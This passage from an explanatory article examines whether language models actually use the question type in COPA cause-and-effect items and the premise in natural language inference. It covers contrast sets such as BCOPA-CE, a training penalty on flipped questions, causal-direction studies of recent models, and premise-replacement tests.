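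That accuracy is almost the same as RoBERTa's on BCOPA-CE. From accuracy alone, the share with both right could have been as low as 46.2%, so GPT-4.1 was about ten points above the minimum. RoBERTa may be at its own minimum of 46% or far above it, and the published score gives no way to tell. (Jiang and Zhai's two versions have the same right answer, so a model that gets exactly one right has changed its answer. In BCOPA-CE, such a model has kept it.)

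Han and Wang report only the combined accuracy on BCOPA-CE. Separate accuracies for its two halves would narrow the range for p, which Jiang and Zhai show can't exceed the lower of the two. For instance, if DeBERTa had scored 90% on COPA's original questions and 54.6% on the opposite ones, it would have answered both correctly for between 44.6% and 54.6% of the pairs. A gap like that would suggest that the model tended to choose the original answers whatever the question.

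Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, recommend giving a point only when a model gets every item in a group right. They trained RoBERTa on a larger set of similar sentences, then tested it on the Winograd Schema Challenge. It chose the right noun in 89.7% of the sentences and in both sentences of 79.4% of the pairs. With 89.7% of sentences right, the lowest possible score on pairs is 2 × 89.7 − 100 = 79.4%, so r was zero. All the model's mistakes came from choosing the same noun in both sentences of a pair, which the 89.7% accuracy alone does not show.

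Scoring by pairs also changes the baseline. A model that guesses each answer independently gets both right in 25% of pairs, while a deterministic model that doesn't use the question never does, although both score 50% on single items. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) used pairs of conversations that differ only in a final cue, which determines which of two earlier values still applies. One small model, Qwen-7B, chose the valid value in both conversations in only 2.7% of pairs. This is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and would happen if the model usually chose the same value regardless of the cue. The largest Llama model tested reached 72.1%.

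### What BCOPA-CE can't show

A high score for pairs could still come from a shortcut. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the two candidate nouns from the Winograd sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model still got both sentences right in 40.4% of the pairs. The fragments should have been impossible to solve, so some of the remaining words must have contained clues to the answers.

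BCOPA-CE may have a similar weakness, because a model needs the question to answer correctly but may not need the premise. The cause leads to the premise and the premise leads to the effect, so the cause usually comes before the effect. Given only "He spoke into the microphone" and "Everyone heard him", most people could say which is the cause. A model might also learn that sentences about feelings, such as "I felt guilty", tend to be effects. Each alternative is right for one question and wrong for the other, but this balance doesn't stop a model from combining the wording of the alternatives with the question. A partial-input baseline without the premise would measure how much this matters, but Han and Wang do not report one.

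Five people wrote one new alternative for each premise, while the other alternative came from COPA, written a decade earlier, so the two may differ in style. A model that chose by style alone would score 50% overall, which is a strength of the design. Style could have more effect on the scores for the separate halves, because the right answer is always the old sentence in one half and always the new one in the other.

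For the encoders, sentence order again replaces the question. The correct pair for each question puts the events in the order they happened, and the wrong pair reverses them. A model could do well by recognizing which pair reads more like a normal sequence of events, without representing a question about causes. ALBERT's pretraining on the order of passages may partly explain its lead.

Finally, the base models had been fine-tuned only on ordinary COPA items, where they seldom needed the question to find the answer. Other benchmarks put contrasting questions in the training set as well. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs similar questions about the same events that have opposite answers, and puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. For example, rising umbrella sales do not cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, but the monsoon season causes both. A model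 that copied the answer from the most similar training question would score worse than chance. Han and Wang's base models had no such contrasts to learn from, so their BCOPA-CE scores reflect what they learned about the question type from 500 COPA items. The same encoders might learn more from other training.

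## Training with and without the question type

When an experimenter hides the question type only at test time, the model may or may not have learned to use it during training. A model that never receives the question type, in training or testing, can't have learned to use it, so its score shows how well a system can do on COPA without that information.

Pedram Hosseini, David Broniatowski and Mona Diab trained models without the question type in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification*. They put the premise first and the alternative second in every item, so even the sentence order didn't show whether the question asked for a cause or an effect. BERT still scored 75.5% on COPA's test set. Other teams had encoded the question type in the sentence order and got 69.5% and 76.5% with BERT.

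Hosseini and colleagues also gave some models extra pretraining on causal statements. One source was GLUCOSE, a collection of about 70,000 explanations of events in short stories, which they turned into sentences such as "The guy answers the phone because the phone is ringing". After this pretraining, RoBERTa scored 85.7% on COPA without the question. Han and Wang's RoBERTa, which had the question but no extra pretraining, scored 86.3%.

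Plain RoBERTa averaged 74.1% without the question, but its runs varied far more than those of the GLUCOSE version. Some of plain RoBERTa's runs probably failed to learn the task, and Han and Wang excluded such runs from their averages. The causal statements therefore probably account for only part of the GLUCOSE version's gain of almost twelve points.

Some of the right answers must also have been lucky guesses. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 85.7% would mean it knew about 71% of all the answers. Even so, most of COPA can evidently be solved without the question.

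### Adding the question in words

On BCOPA-CE, where a question-blind model has to score 50%, the same models performed close to chance. Hosseini and colleagues then added "It is because" to the input for cause questions and "As a result," for effect questions. With these phrases, the GLUCOSE version of RoBERTa scored 66.1%, plain RoBERTa 56.5%, and the best BERT model 54.7%. All their published BCOPA-CE averages are above 50%, so they must come from models that received the phrases.

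It is less clear whether the models had seen the phrases in training. Hosseini and colleagues write that they added the phrases to the inputs "in the test set" and do not mention adding them to the training items. If the phrases appeared only in testing, the models had to rely on what they had learned about "because" and "as a result" in pretraining. In that case, the GLUCOSE version had an advantage, because its extra pretraining contained many such connecting words. Its lead over plain RoBERTa may reflect practice with these words as much as knowledge about events.

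The workshop version of the paper, from May 2022, compares all four combinations, but only on ordinary COPA. The model is a BERT with extra pretraining on statements from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events and their causes and effects. Its accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Tested without the phrases | Tested with the phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the phrases | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Trained with the phrases | 75.5 | 77.9 |

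The bottom row amounts to a masking experiment in which the experimenter deletes an instruction given in words. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, for a retained share of 91%. This drop need not mean that the model made even a little use of the phrases, because the model in the top row lost 2.8 points when it *gained* them, although it then had more information. Any mismatch between training and testing seems to lower accuracy by two or three points, which is enough to explain the whole drop.

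These differences are also small, given that each score is an average of only four runs. For the later version of the paper, the team used eight runs and changed some of the pretraining, and plain BERT's score on BCOPA-CE fell from 55.8% to 51.5%.

### Penalizing a preference under the flipped question

Han and Wang kept the question in the sentence order and changed what the training rewards. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which is normally high when the model prefers the wrong alternative. They added a second term, which is high when the model prefers *either* alternative under the flipped question:

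L = (1 − λ) · L_CE + λ · (z₀ − z₁)²

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right alternative under the true question. z₀ and z₁ are the scores of the two alternatives when the sentences are in the opposite order. Han and Wang reason that neither alternative answers the flipped question, so the model should be neutral between them. They set λ, the weight of the new term, to 0.01.

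Take the COPA item about a man who broke his toe, which asks for the cause. The right alternative is that he dropped a hammer on his foot, and the wrong one is that he got a hole in his sock. With made-up scores, the loss for two models would be:

| | Question-blind model | Model that uses the order |
|---|---|---|
| True question: hammer, sock | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Flipped question: hammer, sock | 4, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
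| L_CE | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| (z₀ − z₁)² | 9 | 0.25 |
| L | 0.138 | 0.051 |

Both models answer the item correctly and with equal confidence, so they would have the same loss in ordinary training. The new term makes the question-blind model's loss almost three times as high.

A question-blind model could reduce the penalty by scoring the hammer closer to the other alternative, but L_CE would then rise. With λ at 0.01, the lowest loss it can reach is 0.137, at a gap of about 2.8 points between the alternatives, which is hardly any improvement. To reduce the loss much further, the model has to treat the two orders differently. The penalty can therefore encourage a model to use the question without making it less accurate on ordinary items.

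Han and Wang trained all four encoders with the penalty and tested them on COPA and BCOPA-CE. They also trained a third version of each model without the penalty, on Balanced COPA, the set in which every training item has a twin with a different premise and the other alternative as its answer. These are their accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | COPA: standard | COPA: penalty | COPA: Balanced | BCOPA-CE: standard | BCOPA-CE: penalty | BCOPA-CE: Balanced |
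|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 51.5 | 64.1 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 73.0 | 83.9 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 71.4 |
| DeBERTa | 91.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 69.8 |

The penalty raised BCOPA-CE scores by 6 to 14 points, with DeBERTa gaining the most. DeBERTa answered both questions correctly for at most 72.3% of premises with standard training and at least 72.6% with the penalty, so this percentage must have risen. For the other three models, the possible ranges for this percentage overlap, so some of their gain could have come from getting both questions wrong less often.

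BERT's improvement is informative for another reason. After standard training, it was hard to tell whether BERT was unable to learn what the order meant or just had little reason to. The training items were the same in both cases, and the penalty alone took it from 51.5% to 64.1%, so BERT could learn at least part of the convention. (Hosseini and colleagues note that their best model, at 66.1%, beat this result, but theirs was a RoBERTa. Han and Wang's RoBERTa reached 83.9% with the penalty.)

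The gains on COPA were only 0.6 to 1.6 points. Small gains are expected on a test that seldom requires the question, but the penalty may not have caused them. Han and Wang tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, separately for the models with the penalty. DeBERTa's, for example, was twice as high as in standard training. They don't report a run with the new learning rate and no penalty, which would have separated the effects of the two changes. Different learning rates seem unlikely to explain the gains of ten points or more on BCOPA-CE.

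### What Balanced COPA taught the models

Training on Balanced COPA instead lowered the three stronger encoders' scores on BCOPA-CE. RoBERTa lost 3.8 points, ALBERT 9.1 and DeBERTa 2.5, while BERT stayed near 50%.

Training on Balanced COPA still reduced the models' reliance on word cues, as intended. On COPA's Hard items, which a model can't reliably answer from word cues in the alternatives, Han and Wang's BERT improved from 61.6% to 69.7% and their RoBERTa from 83.1% to 87.0%. The penalty raised these scores only to 63.6% and 84.5%. For these two models, Balanced COPA therefore worked better than the penalty against reliance on word cues, though the penalty did more to keep them from ignoring the question.

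Each twin keeps the question type of its original, so one shortcut can disappear while the other remains. The 500 twins added to the training set train the model to compare events with premises, but they include no cases where the same premise has different answers to different questions.

Han and Wang conjecture that models learn to rely more on similarity of meaning because each pair of alternatives appears twice. Their other experiments partly support this. After training on Balanced COPA, ALBERT scored 25.2 points lower with the premise as a third choice than with a random third choice, compared with 14.7 points lower after standard training. Masking the question lowered its accuracy by only 3.8 points, compared with 7.8 after standard training. ALBERT had used the order more than any other encoder, but it seems to have relied on the order much less after training on Balanced COPA.

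DeBERTa fits the conjecture less well. It was slightly less attracted to the repeated premise after training on Balanced COPA, but its BCOPA-CE score still fell. Perhaps the score fell simply because more of the items reward the model for ignoring the order, whether or not their alternatives appear twice. Training on a balanced set of the original size, as Kavumba and colleagues also did, and then testing on BCOPA-CE would help to separate the effect of the twins from that of extra training, but Han and Wang report no such test.

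### Whether indifference is the right target

The penalty helps on BCOPA-CE even though it teaches a model to have no preference under the flipped question and BCOPA-CE requires a clear preference under both questions. This is probably because the encoders score each pair of sentences separately, so a model can satisfy the penalty by scoring a related event in the wrong order as low as an unrelated one. For example, "The man broke his toe. He dropped a hammer on his foot" should then score no higher than the same premise followed by the hole in the sock. The wrong alternative in BCOPA-CE is always a related event in the wrong order, so a model that scores such events low will reject it.

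However, the target is wrong for items whose other alternative answers the flipped question. For instance, in Han and Wang's own example of the banished children, the trampled garden is the cause, and they label the ball in the yard as the effect. If the label is right, a good model should choose the ball when the question asks for the effect. If it scores the ball 4 and the garden 1, the squared difference is 9, which adds 0.09 to the loss. A model that wrongly chose the garden by 4 to 1 would receive the same penalty, because squaring removes the sign.

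This item comes from COPA's development set, which supplied the training data, so the penalty was probably applied to it in most runs. The assumption behind the penalty is false for this item. It is also false for items like the one about the grounded teenager, where the right answer fits both questions and the model should keep its preference.

Nobody seems to have counted how many training items are like this. The results on BCOPA-CE suggest that there are too few to cancel the benefit, or that a weight of 0.01 is too small for them to do much harm. People could answer the training items under the flipped question. The penalty could then apply only to items where they had no clear preference, and their choice could serve as the right answer for the rest.

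Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, trained models toward the reversed answer in this way. One of their items describes someone looking at the sun from Earth and from Mercury, and asks on which planet the sun would appear larger. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" changes the answer from Mercury to Earth, so a program can write the new item and its answer together. They added such items to the training data and also tried a further term in the loss:

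L_sym = | log p(a | q) − log p(a′ | q′) |

Here q and a are the original question and its right answer, q′ and a′ are the reversed ones, and p is the probability the model gives the answer after reading the accompanying text. A model that gave Mercury 90% under both questions would have a loss of log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. A model that gave the right planet 90% each time would have a loss of zero, but so would one that gave each planet 50%. Since this term doesn't penalize a model for having no preference, the model has to learn which answer is right from the labelled answers.

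Most of the improvement came from the added items. On comparison questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, RoBERTa failed to give opposite answers to opposite questions in 65.2% of cases. Adding about 3,500 items to some 90,000 reduced this to 6.3%, and also adding the extra loss term gave 7.2%. On QuaRel, the set with the planets, the added items reduced inconsistency from 19.2% to 13.5%, but ordinary paraphrases also reduced it to 14.5%, so much of the benefit there may have come from more varied training data.

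COPA is harder to extend, because changing "cause" to "effect" doesn't automatically make the other alternative right. Someone has to write a new sentence, as Han and Wang's five writers did for the test items of BCOPA-CE. Han and Wang did not report training on items of this kind.

A model can train on contrasting questions without learning the contrast. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on CausalFlip, where each test question has a twin in the training set with the opposite answer. The training set contained both kinds of question in equal numbers. On items in which one event may cause two others, the model scored 52.9% before training and 52.4% after training on the answers alone. It scored 89.2% when the training examples also included brief reasoning before the answer.

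That gain is hard to interpret because the added statements describe how the events are causally connected, and the same events appear in the test questions. The model may have learned to work out what each question asks, or it may have learned how those particular events are connected and applied that knowledge to the second question. Testing it on pairs about entirely new events would help distinguish these explanations.

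## Cause and effect questions put to recent language models

The encoders in the 2021 experiments had to work out the question type from the order of two sentences. Recent language models are given the question in words, and they answer nearly every COPA item correctly. Roemmele and Gordon measured 97.6% for Llama2-70B, 93.8% for Mistral-7B, which is a tenth the size, and 90.2% for Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. *EnDive* (2025) rewrites existing test items in five varieties of English besides Standard American. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered about 95% of the COPA items correctly in Standard American English and between 93% and 96% in the other varieties, so stronger models have at most a few points left to gain.

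A question-blind model could come close to these scores. Suppose it is always right when only one alternative is related to the premise, and guesses when both are related and the question decides between them. If it guesses on d per cent of the items, its expected score is 100 − d/2 per cent. A score of 97.6% then corresponds to guessing on 24 of the 500 test items (d = 4.8), and a score of 95% to guessing on 50. Nobody seems to have counted how many COPA items depend on the question. Llama2-70B must have used the question on many of them if there are 100, but its score is no evidence either way if there are only 20.

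The models' training text may also have included the test. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the articles behind COPA's questions date mainly from August and September 2008, so they may be in the training text. Roemmele and Gordon note that the test items themselves are online too. But when they gave eleven models a few COPA items and asked for new ones, no model reproduced a COPA item that wasn't among the samples. Training on an item might still help a model choose the right answer, even if the model never reproduces the item.

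*CLEAR-3K* (2025) also provides direct evidence that models mistake relatedness for causation. Given an assertion and a reason, models must judge whether the reason explains the assertion. They were more likely to say that it did when the two shared vocabulary or concepts, whether or not the explanation was valid. Larger models recognized more valid explanations but also accepted more false ones because of this overlap. Relying on such overlap would lead to the right answer on many COPA items.

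### Errors of direction

Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler (2022), in *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs*, tested whether models could identify causal direction in pairs such as "My car got dirty. I washed the car." They asked which sentence caused the other, then swapped the sentences or asked the opposite question. As in BCOPA-CE, the opposite question has the opposite answer. The models did worse when the form of the prompt conflicted with its content, and Hobbhahn and colleagues concluded that the answers depended partly on presentation.

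Later studies found a similar weakness in how models handle the order in which a text presents events. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), models did very well when a story told events in causal order and worse when it told them in reverse. The difference disappeared when a model first wrote out the causal links and then answered from those links alone, but it returned when the model could see the story again. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) found that some models did significantly worse when the effect was mentioned before the cause, especially without a word such as "because".

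A COPA prompt that states the question in words normally puts the premise first, so in a cause item the model reads the effect before its cause. A model that tends to treat the first event mentioned as the cause should do worse on cause items than on effect items. Anyone who swaps the two questions should therefore report results for cause and effect items separately.

The answer format can affect accuracy as much as the order of events does. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) compares sentences such as "I was so happy that I cried", where happiness is the cause, with sentences such as "I was so happy that I was freed", where it is the effect. Asked whether the first part of the sentence caused the second, GPT-4 was right on 84.0% of the first kind but only 8.9% of the second. When it had to choose between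 "part 1 because part 2" and the reverse, it scored 54.8% and 79.3% respectively. Offering this choice raised GPT-4's average accuracy across the two kinds from 46% to 67%, but lowered Llama 2's from 70% to 62%.

Models newer than GPT-4 also have trouble with the direction of cause and effect. Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, asked seven models which of four words best connected two sentences: "so", "because", "then" or "after". If "The coffee was bitter" comes before "The child spit the coffee out", the right word is "so", and in the opposite order it is "because". The set has 600 sentence pairs in both orders, and native English speakers' ratings determined the right answers. GPT-4o did best, but even the top models struggled to reach 80% accuracy.

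That figure combines two kinds of error. A model that answers "then" instead of "so" has the order of events right and misses only the causal link, while one that answers "because" reverses the direction. Miliani and colleagues found that models often confused temporal relations with causal ones, so errors of direction explain only part of the shortfall. The open models also did better when the experimenters didn't ask them a question, but measured the probability each model assigned to the sentences with each connecting word and counted the most probable version as its answer.

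In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) counted reversed answers separately. They gave 13 open models passages from 12 datasets, including COPA. One task was to decide whether the passage stated a causal relation, and the other was to copy out the cause and the effect. The best average scores were 49.6% for detection, from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 47.1% for extraction, from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

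Few of the errors in extraction were errors of direction. These are the main outcomes for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Outcome | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Correct cause and effect | 45.6% |
| No answer | 35.7% |
| Incorrect phrases | 6.1% |
| Invented content | 4.5% |
| Cause and effect reversed | 4.1% |

The model reversed cause and effect in about 8% of the outputs that were either correct or reversed. But this is an easier test of direction than COPA, because the passages state the causal relation and the model doesn't have to judge it from general knowledge.

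The low detection scores are also hard to attribute to a lack of causal understanding. One eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 2.5% on this yes-or-no task, so it must have often failed to give a usable answer or said no to nearly everything. Prompt wording can have effects this large. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts with labelled causes and effects, one version of Mistral-7B scored 0.42 out of 1 for cause-effect pairs with one prompting method and 0.02 with another.

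A result from Anuyah and colleagues is relevant to whether models understand the word "cause" or merely react to it. The best detector scored 66.0% on single sentences without causal words and 47.7% on those with them. In the second group, even sentences without a causal relation, such as "The cause of the rash is unknown", contained causal words. The researchers think these words misled the models.

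### Direction in a model's internal states

A model that answers yes to both "Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?" may not have encoded the direction of the question, or may have encoded it without using it in the answer. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tried to tell these cases apart by looking inside the models.

Ding and Zhang took yes/no questions from CLadder, a benchmark of short stories about causes. Their main test used 80 items in which the story contradicts common sense. One describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer is the one that follows from the story. They paired each question with a version that swapped the cause and the effect.

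As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a vector for every word or part of a word, called a hidden state. Ding and Zhang took the hidden state h at the end of the prompt and trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier:

P = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. Ding and Zhang trained the probe on items where the story agrees with common sense, then applied it without further training to the 80 items where the story doesn't. On those 80 items, they also checked whether the language model gave "Yes" or "No" the higher probability as its next word.

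Across nine open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes/no answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, and the larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but fall back on common sense when they answer.

The second half of this conclusion doesn't fit all the models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered yes to all 80 items, so their answers followed neither the story nor common sense. They scored 47.5% because yes was correct for that share of the items. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered yes to 92.5% of the items and the 32-billion one to only 18.8%, so a general bias toward yes or no probably explains much of the failure.

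Changing the answer format made a large difference to accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B answered 26.3% of the items correctly when asked "Did A cause B?", but 98.8% when asked to choose between an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to A. The other Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and Mistral-7B also did best with the arrow format.

But the two formats may not test the same thing. In the smoking example, the story is consistent with common sense in that smoking affects cancer and cancer doesn't affect smoking. It differs only on whether smoking causes or prevents cancer. A model could therefore choose the right arrow from common sense, even if it had misunderstood the story. Ding and Zhang report that the two directions remained easy to separate when they replaced the candidates' names with placeholders, which is some evidence against this explanation.

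The probe's success is open to a similar doubt. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it learned is partly confounded with the question's format, so the probe may partly have detected which way round the question was asked, which the prompt states outright. That would still mean that the hidden state encoded the question type, but not that the model had worked out the answer. The probe also depended on the wording, averaging 67.2% when they trained it on one phrasing of the items and tested it on another.

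To deal with such problems, Ding and Zhang wrote stricter items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these items, the probe of Qwen2.5-14B's internal state and the model's yes/no answers were both right every time. The gap between internal state and answer therefore exists only on some items.

In another experiment, Ding and Zhang took 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly and replaced the hidden state in a late layer with one from a matching commonsense item. This corrected 57.1% of the answers. Adjusting the hidden state only along a single direction derived from the commonsense pairs had no detectable effect.

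Because such a gap is possible, an unchanged answer in a masking experiment shows only that the question type had no effect on the choice. The model may still have encoded the question type. The tested models are also much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, which may express the direction more reliably.

### Four worded versions of a COPA item

Han and Wang randomized the question type in their masking experiment. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of it for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow written requests, or for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nobody appears to have published a BCOPA-CE score for either kind of model.

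With such models, an experimenter can change the question in words and leave the order of the sentences alone. One COPA item has the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks for the cause. The alternatives are "The sun was rising", which is right, and "The grass was cut". A shadow can't make the sun rise or cut the grass, so neither alternative is a possible effect. The four versions would look like this:

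| Version | Question | What a model that reads the question should choose | What a model that just picks the related event chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | What was the cause of this? | The sun was rising | The sun was rising |
| Deleted | None | The sun was rising, as the only related event | The sun was rising |
| Flipped | What happened as a result? | Neither fits, so either choice is defensible | The sun was rising |
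| Flipped, with "neither" | What happened as a result? | Neither | The sun was rising |

The first two versions can't distinguish the models, because a careful reader who doesn't see the question can still infer that it probably asked for a cause, or simply choose the event related to shadows. A good model should therefore be just as accurate on an item like this when the question is deleted.

The flipped version is the worded equivalent of Han and Wang's test and has the same weakness, since a model that detects the problem might still choose the sun. Adding "neither" as an option lets such a model reject both answers. If it chooses the sun when forced but "neither" when allowed, its forced answer was a fallback.

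A model that chooses the sun even when "neither" is available is harder to judge, because it may be ignoring the question or still correcting what looks like a mistake. The prompt could rule out some of these corrections by stating that certain questions have no right answer.

The fourth version needs a control, because a model biased toward choosing "neither" would also pass. The experimenter should offer the same three choices with the true question, where the right answer is still the sun. As in BCOPA-CE, a model that ignores the question can then average no more than 50% over the two questions, but this control doesn't require writing new sentences.

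In a prompt like Roemmele and Gordon's, the unfinished sentence at the end has to change along with the question. For the deleted version, the solved items at the start should also omit the question. For the flipped versions, the solved items should keep their true questions, because pairing a flipped question with the original answer would teach the model to ignore the question. If the test offers "neither" as a choice, at least one solved item should have it as the answer.

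Some COPA items do not suit the fourth version because one of the alternatives fits the flipped question, as in the items about the grounded teenager and the pouring rain. People would first have to answer the flipped items with "neither" as an option, and the test would use only the items for which most people chose "neither".

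## Ignoring the premise in natural language inference

Flipped COPA questions often have no right answer, but natural language inference (NLI) has the label "neutral" for cases where the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. When an experimenter replaces the premise with an unrelated sentence, the right answer usually becomes "neutral". The experimenter can then count answers of "entailment" or "contradiction" as errors.

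Researchers suspected that models might ignore the premise because of how people wrote the data. SNLI, the first large English NLI dataset, contains 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. Crowdworkers read a caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label, and their habits left clues. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, mention "no", "sleeping" and "cat" as words that earlier researchers had found often in contradictions. Language models leave clues too when they write the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) looks for give-away words by calculating

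p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of hypotheses containing word w that have label l. Such words allow a simple classifier to beat the most common label without seeing any premises.

### Four designs

A clue in the hypotheses gives a model the opportunity to ignore the premise. Whether a particular model does so is a separate question, and it needs a different experiment. The examples in this table come from Elazar and colleagues:

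| Design | Model trained on | Test input | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | Premise and hypothesis | "The other men shuffled." / "The other men were shuffled around." | How accurate the model is |
| Partial-input baseline | Hypothesis only | "The other men were shuffled around." | Whether hypotheses contain clues to the labels |
| Removal | Premise and hypothesis | "The other men were shuffled around." | How the model reacts to a missing premise |
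| Replacement | Premise and hypothesis | "The dog barked." / "The other men were shuffled around." | Whether the premise affects the model's answer |

The partial-input baseline had to rely on clues in the hypotheses, but a model trained on both sentences may have learned something else.

Removing the premise tests the right model, but either result is ambiguous. If the model gives the same answer without the premise, it may have ignored the premise all along, or it may have used the premise when it was present and relied on the hypothesis alone when it wasn't. If the answer changes, the model may have relied on the premise, or the incomplete input may have disrupted its prediction.

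Models react strangely to incomplete input. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed the least important words from SNLI hypotheses one at a time. One hypothesis shrank to the word "dancing", and the model still gave its original answer. Models were about as confident on such fragments as before, and sometimes more so, although people could make no sense of them. Incomplete input can also push a model towards one label. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), one language model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in three datasets.

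Replacing the premise keeps the input closer to the training data, because the input still consists of two complete sentences, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. Crowdworkers wrote neutral hypotheses while looking at the caption, so even neutral training pairs are usually about the same scene, and a model may never have learned how to handle two unrelated sentences.

The COPA experiments can be classified in the same way. Hosseini and colleagues' models that never received the question type are partial-input baselines. Testing a model without the phrases it had in training is a removal test. Han and Wang's masking is a replacement test because the trained model still gets a question type, though it may be the wrong one. This test is weaker than replacing an NLI premise because about half the items keep their original question type by chance and many of the others have no right answer.

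### Editing the premise by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger used a stricter form of replacement in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They first trained two copies of RoBERTa on SNLI, one on hypotheses alone and one on premise-hypothesis pairs. The hypothesis-only model answered 70% of the test items correctly, and the full-input model answered 91%.

If 70% is about the best that any model can do from the hypotheses alone, the full-input model could not have reached 91% by ignoring every premise. The premise must have made a difference on at least 21% of the items, or about 2,100 of the 10,000 in the test set. The two scores don't show whether it mattered on the remaining items, where the hypothesis may have been enough.

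To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger selected items that a model could answer using shortcuts. Either the hypothesis-only model or a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases in both sentences had to have answered the item correctly. They then rewrote the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis alone. In one item, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, the girl sits on an ox that is carrying her through the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

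As in BCOPA-CE, a model that ignores the part that changes, here the premise, can't be right both times.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. One of them made the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the old or the intended label. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78. The full-input RoBERTa, with no further training, had these accuracies on the edited items:

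| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The other 300 items came from defeasible NLI, a related task in which the premise leaves the hypothesis open and the model decides whether a third sentence, the update, makes the hypothesis more or less likely. One item is about a concert with the audience in the dark. The update "Blackout curtains cover the windows" makes the original hypothesis, that the concert is at night, less likely, and the edited hypothesis, that it is in the daytime, more likely. A model that saw only the updates had scored 65% on the ordinary test, compared with 82% for the full-input model. On the edited items, the full-input model scored 76% when the right answer changed to "more likely" and 75% when it changed to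 "less likely".

To check whether the edits had introduced new give-away words, Srikanth and Rudinger ran the word-counting classifier on the edited items. It scored only 16% on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the defeasible half, so RoBERTa must have used something beyond the word patterns that this classifier had learned.

The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa was right on only 21 of 50 items and often still answered "neutral". This may be partly due to how crowdworkers wrote neutral hypotheses. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, describe a common strategy of adding a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention, such as a lake when the caption says only that some men are standing by the water. Such a hypothesis follows only if the new premise supplies the detail, and the model has to detect that it does. RoBERTa may have ignored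 the new premise in these cases, or it may have used it but failed to make the inference.

These results support Srikanth and Rudinger's view that a strong partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a full-input model ignores the premise. Their title ends with "but they don't", which is a stronger claim. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items, so it got about a quarter wrong, and the published figures come from the best of five training runs. In the paper, Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge that the model overcame the shortcuts in "many, but not all, cases".

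### Replacing the premise at random

Writing new premises by hand takes time, which limits how many models and datasets researchers can test. Elazar and colleagues automated the process in their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary items and keep those for which it predicts entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with one from a randomly chosen item in the same dataset.
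3. Run the model again and record whether its prediction changes.
4. Repeat with five random premises per item and average the results.

The model's attentiveness to the premise is the percentage of its predictions that change after the swap. The test leaves out items the model labels neutral, because their label should stay neutral.

The test depends on randomly paired sentences being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked this by examining 50 new pairs from each of ten datasets, which covered NLI, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. The model's original answer had become wrong for all 50 pairs in six datasets and for 92% to 98% of pairs in the other four.

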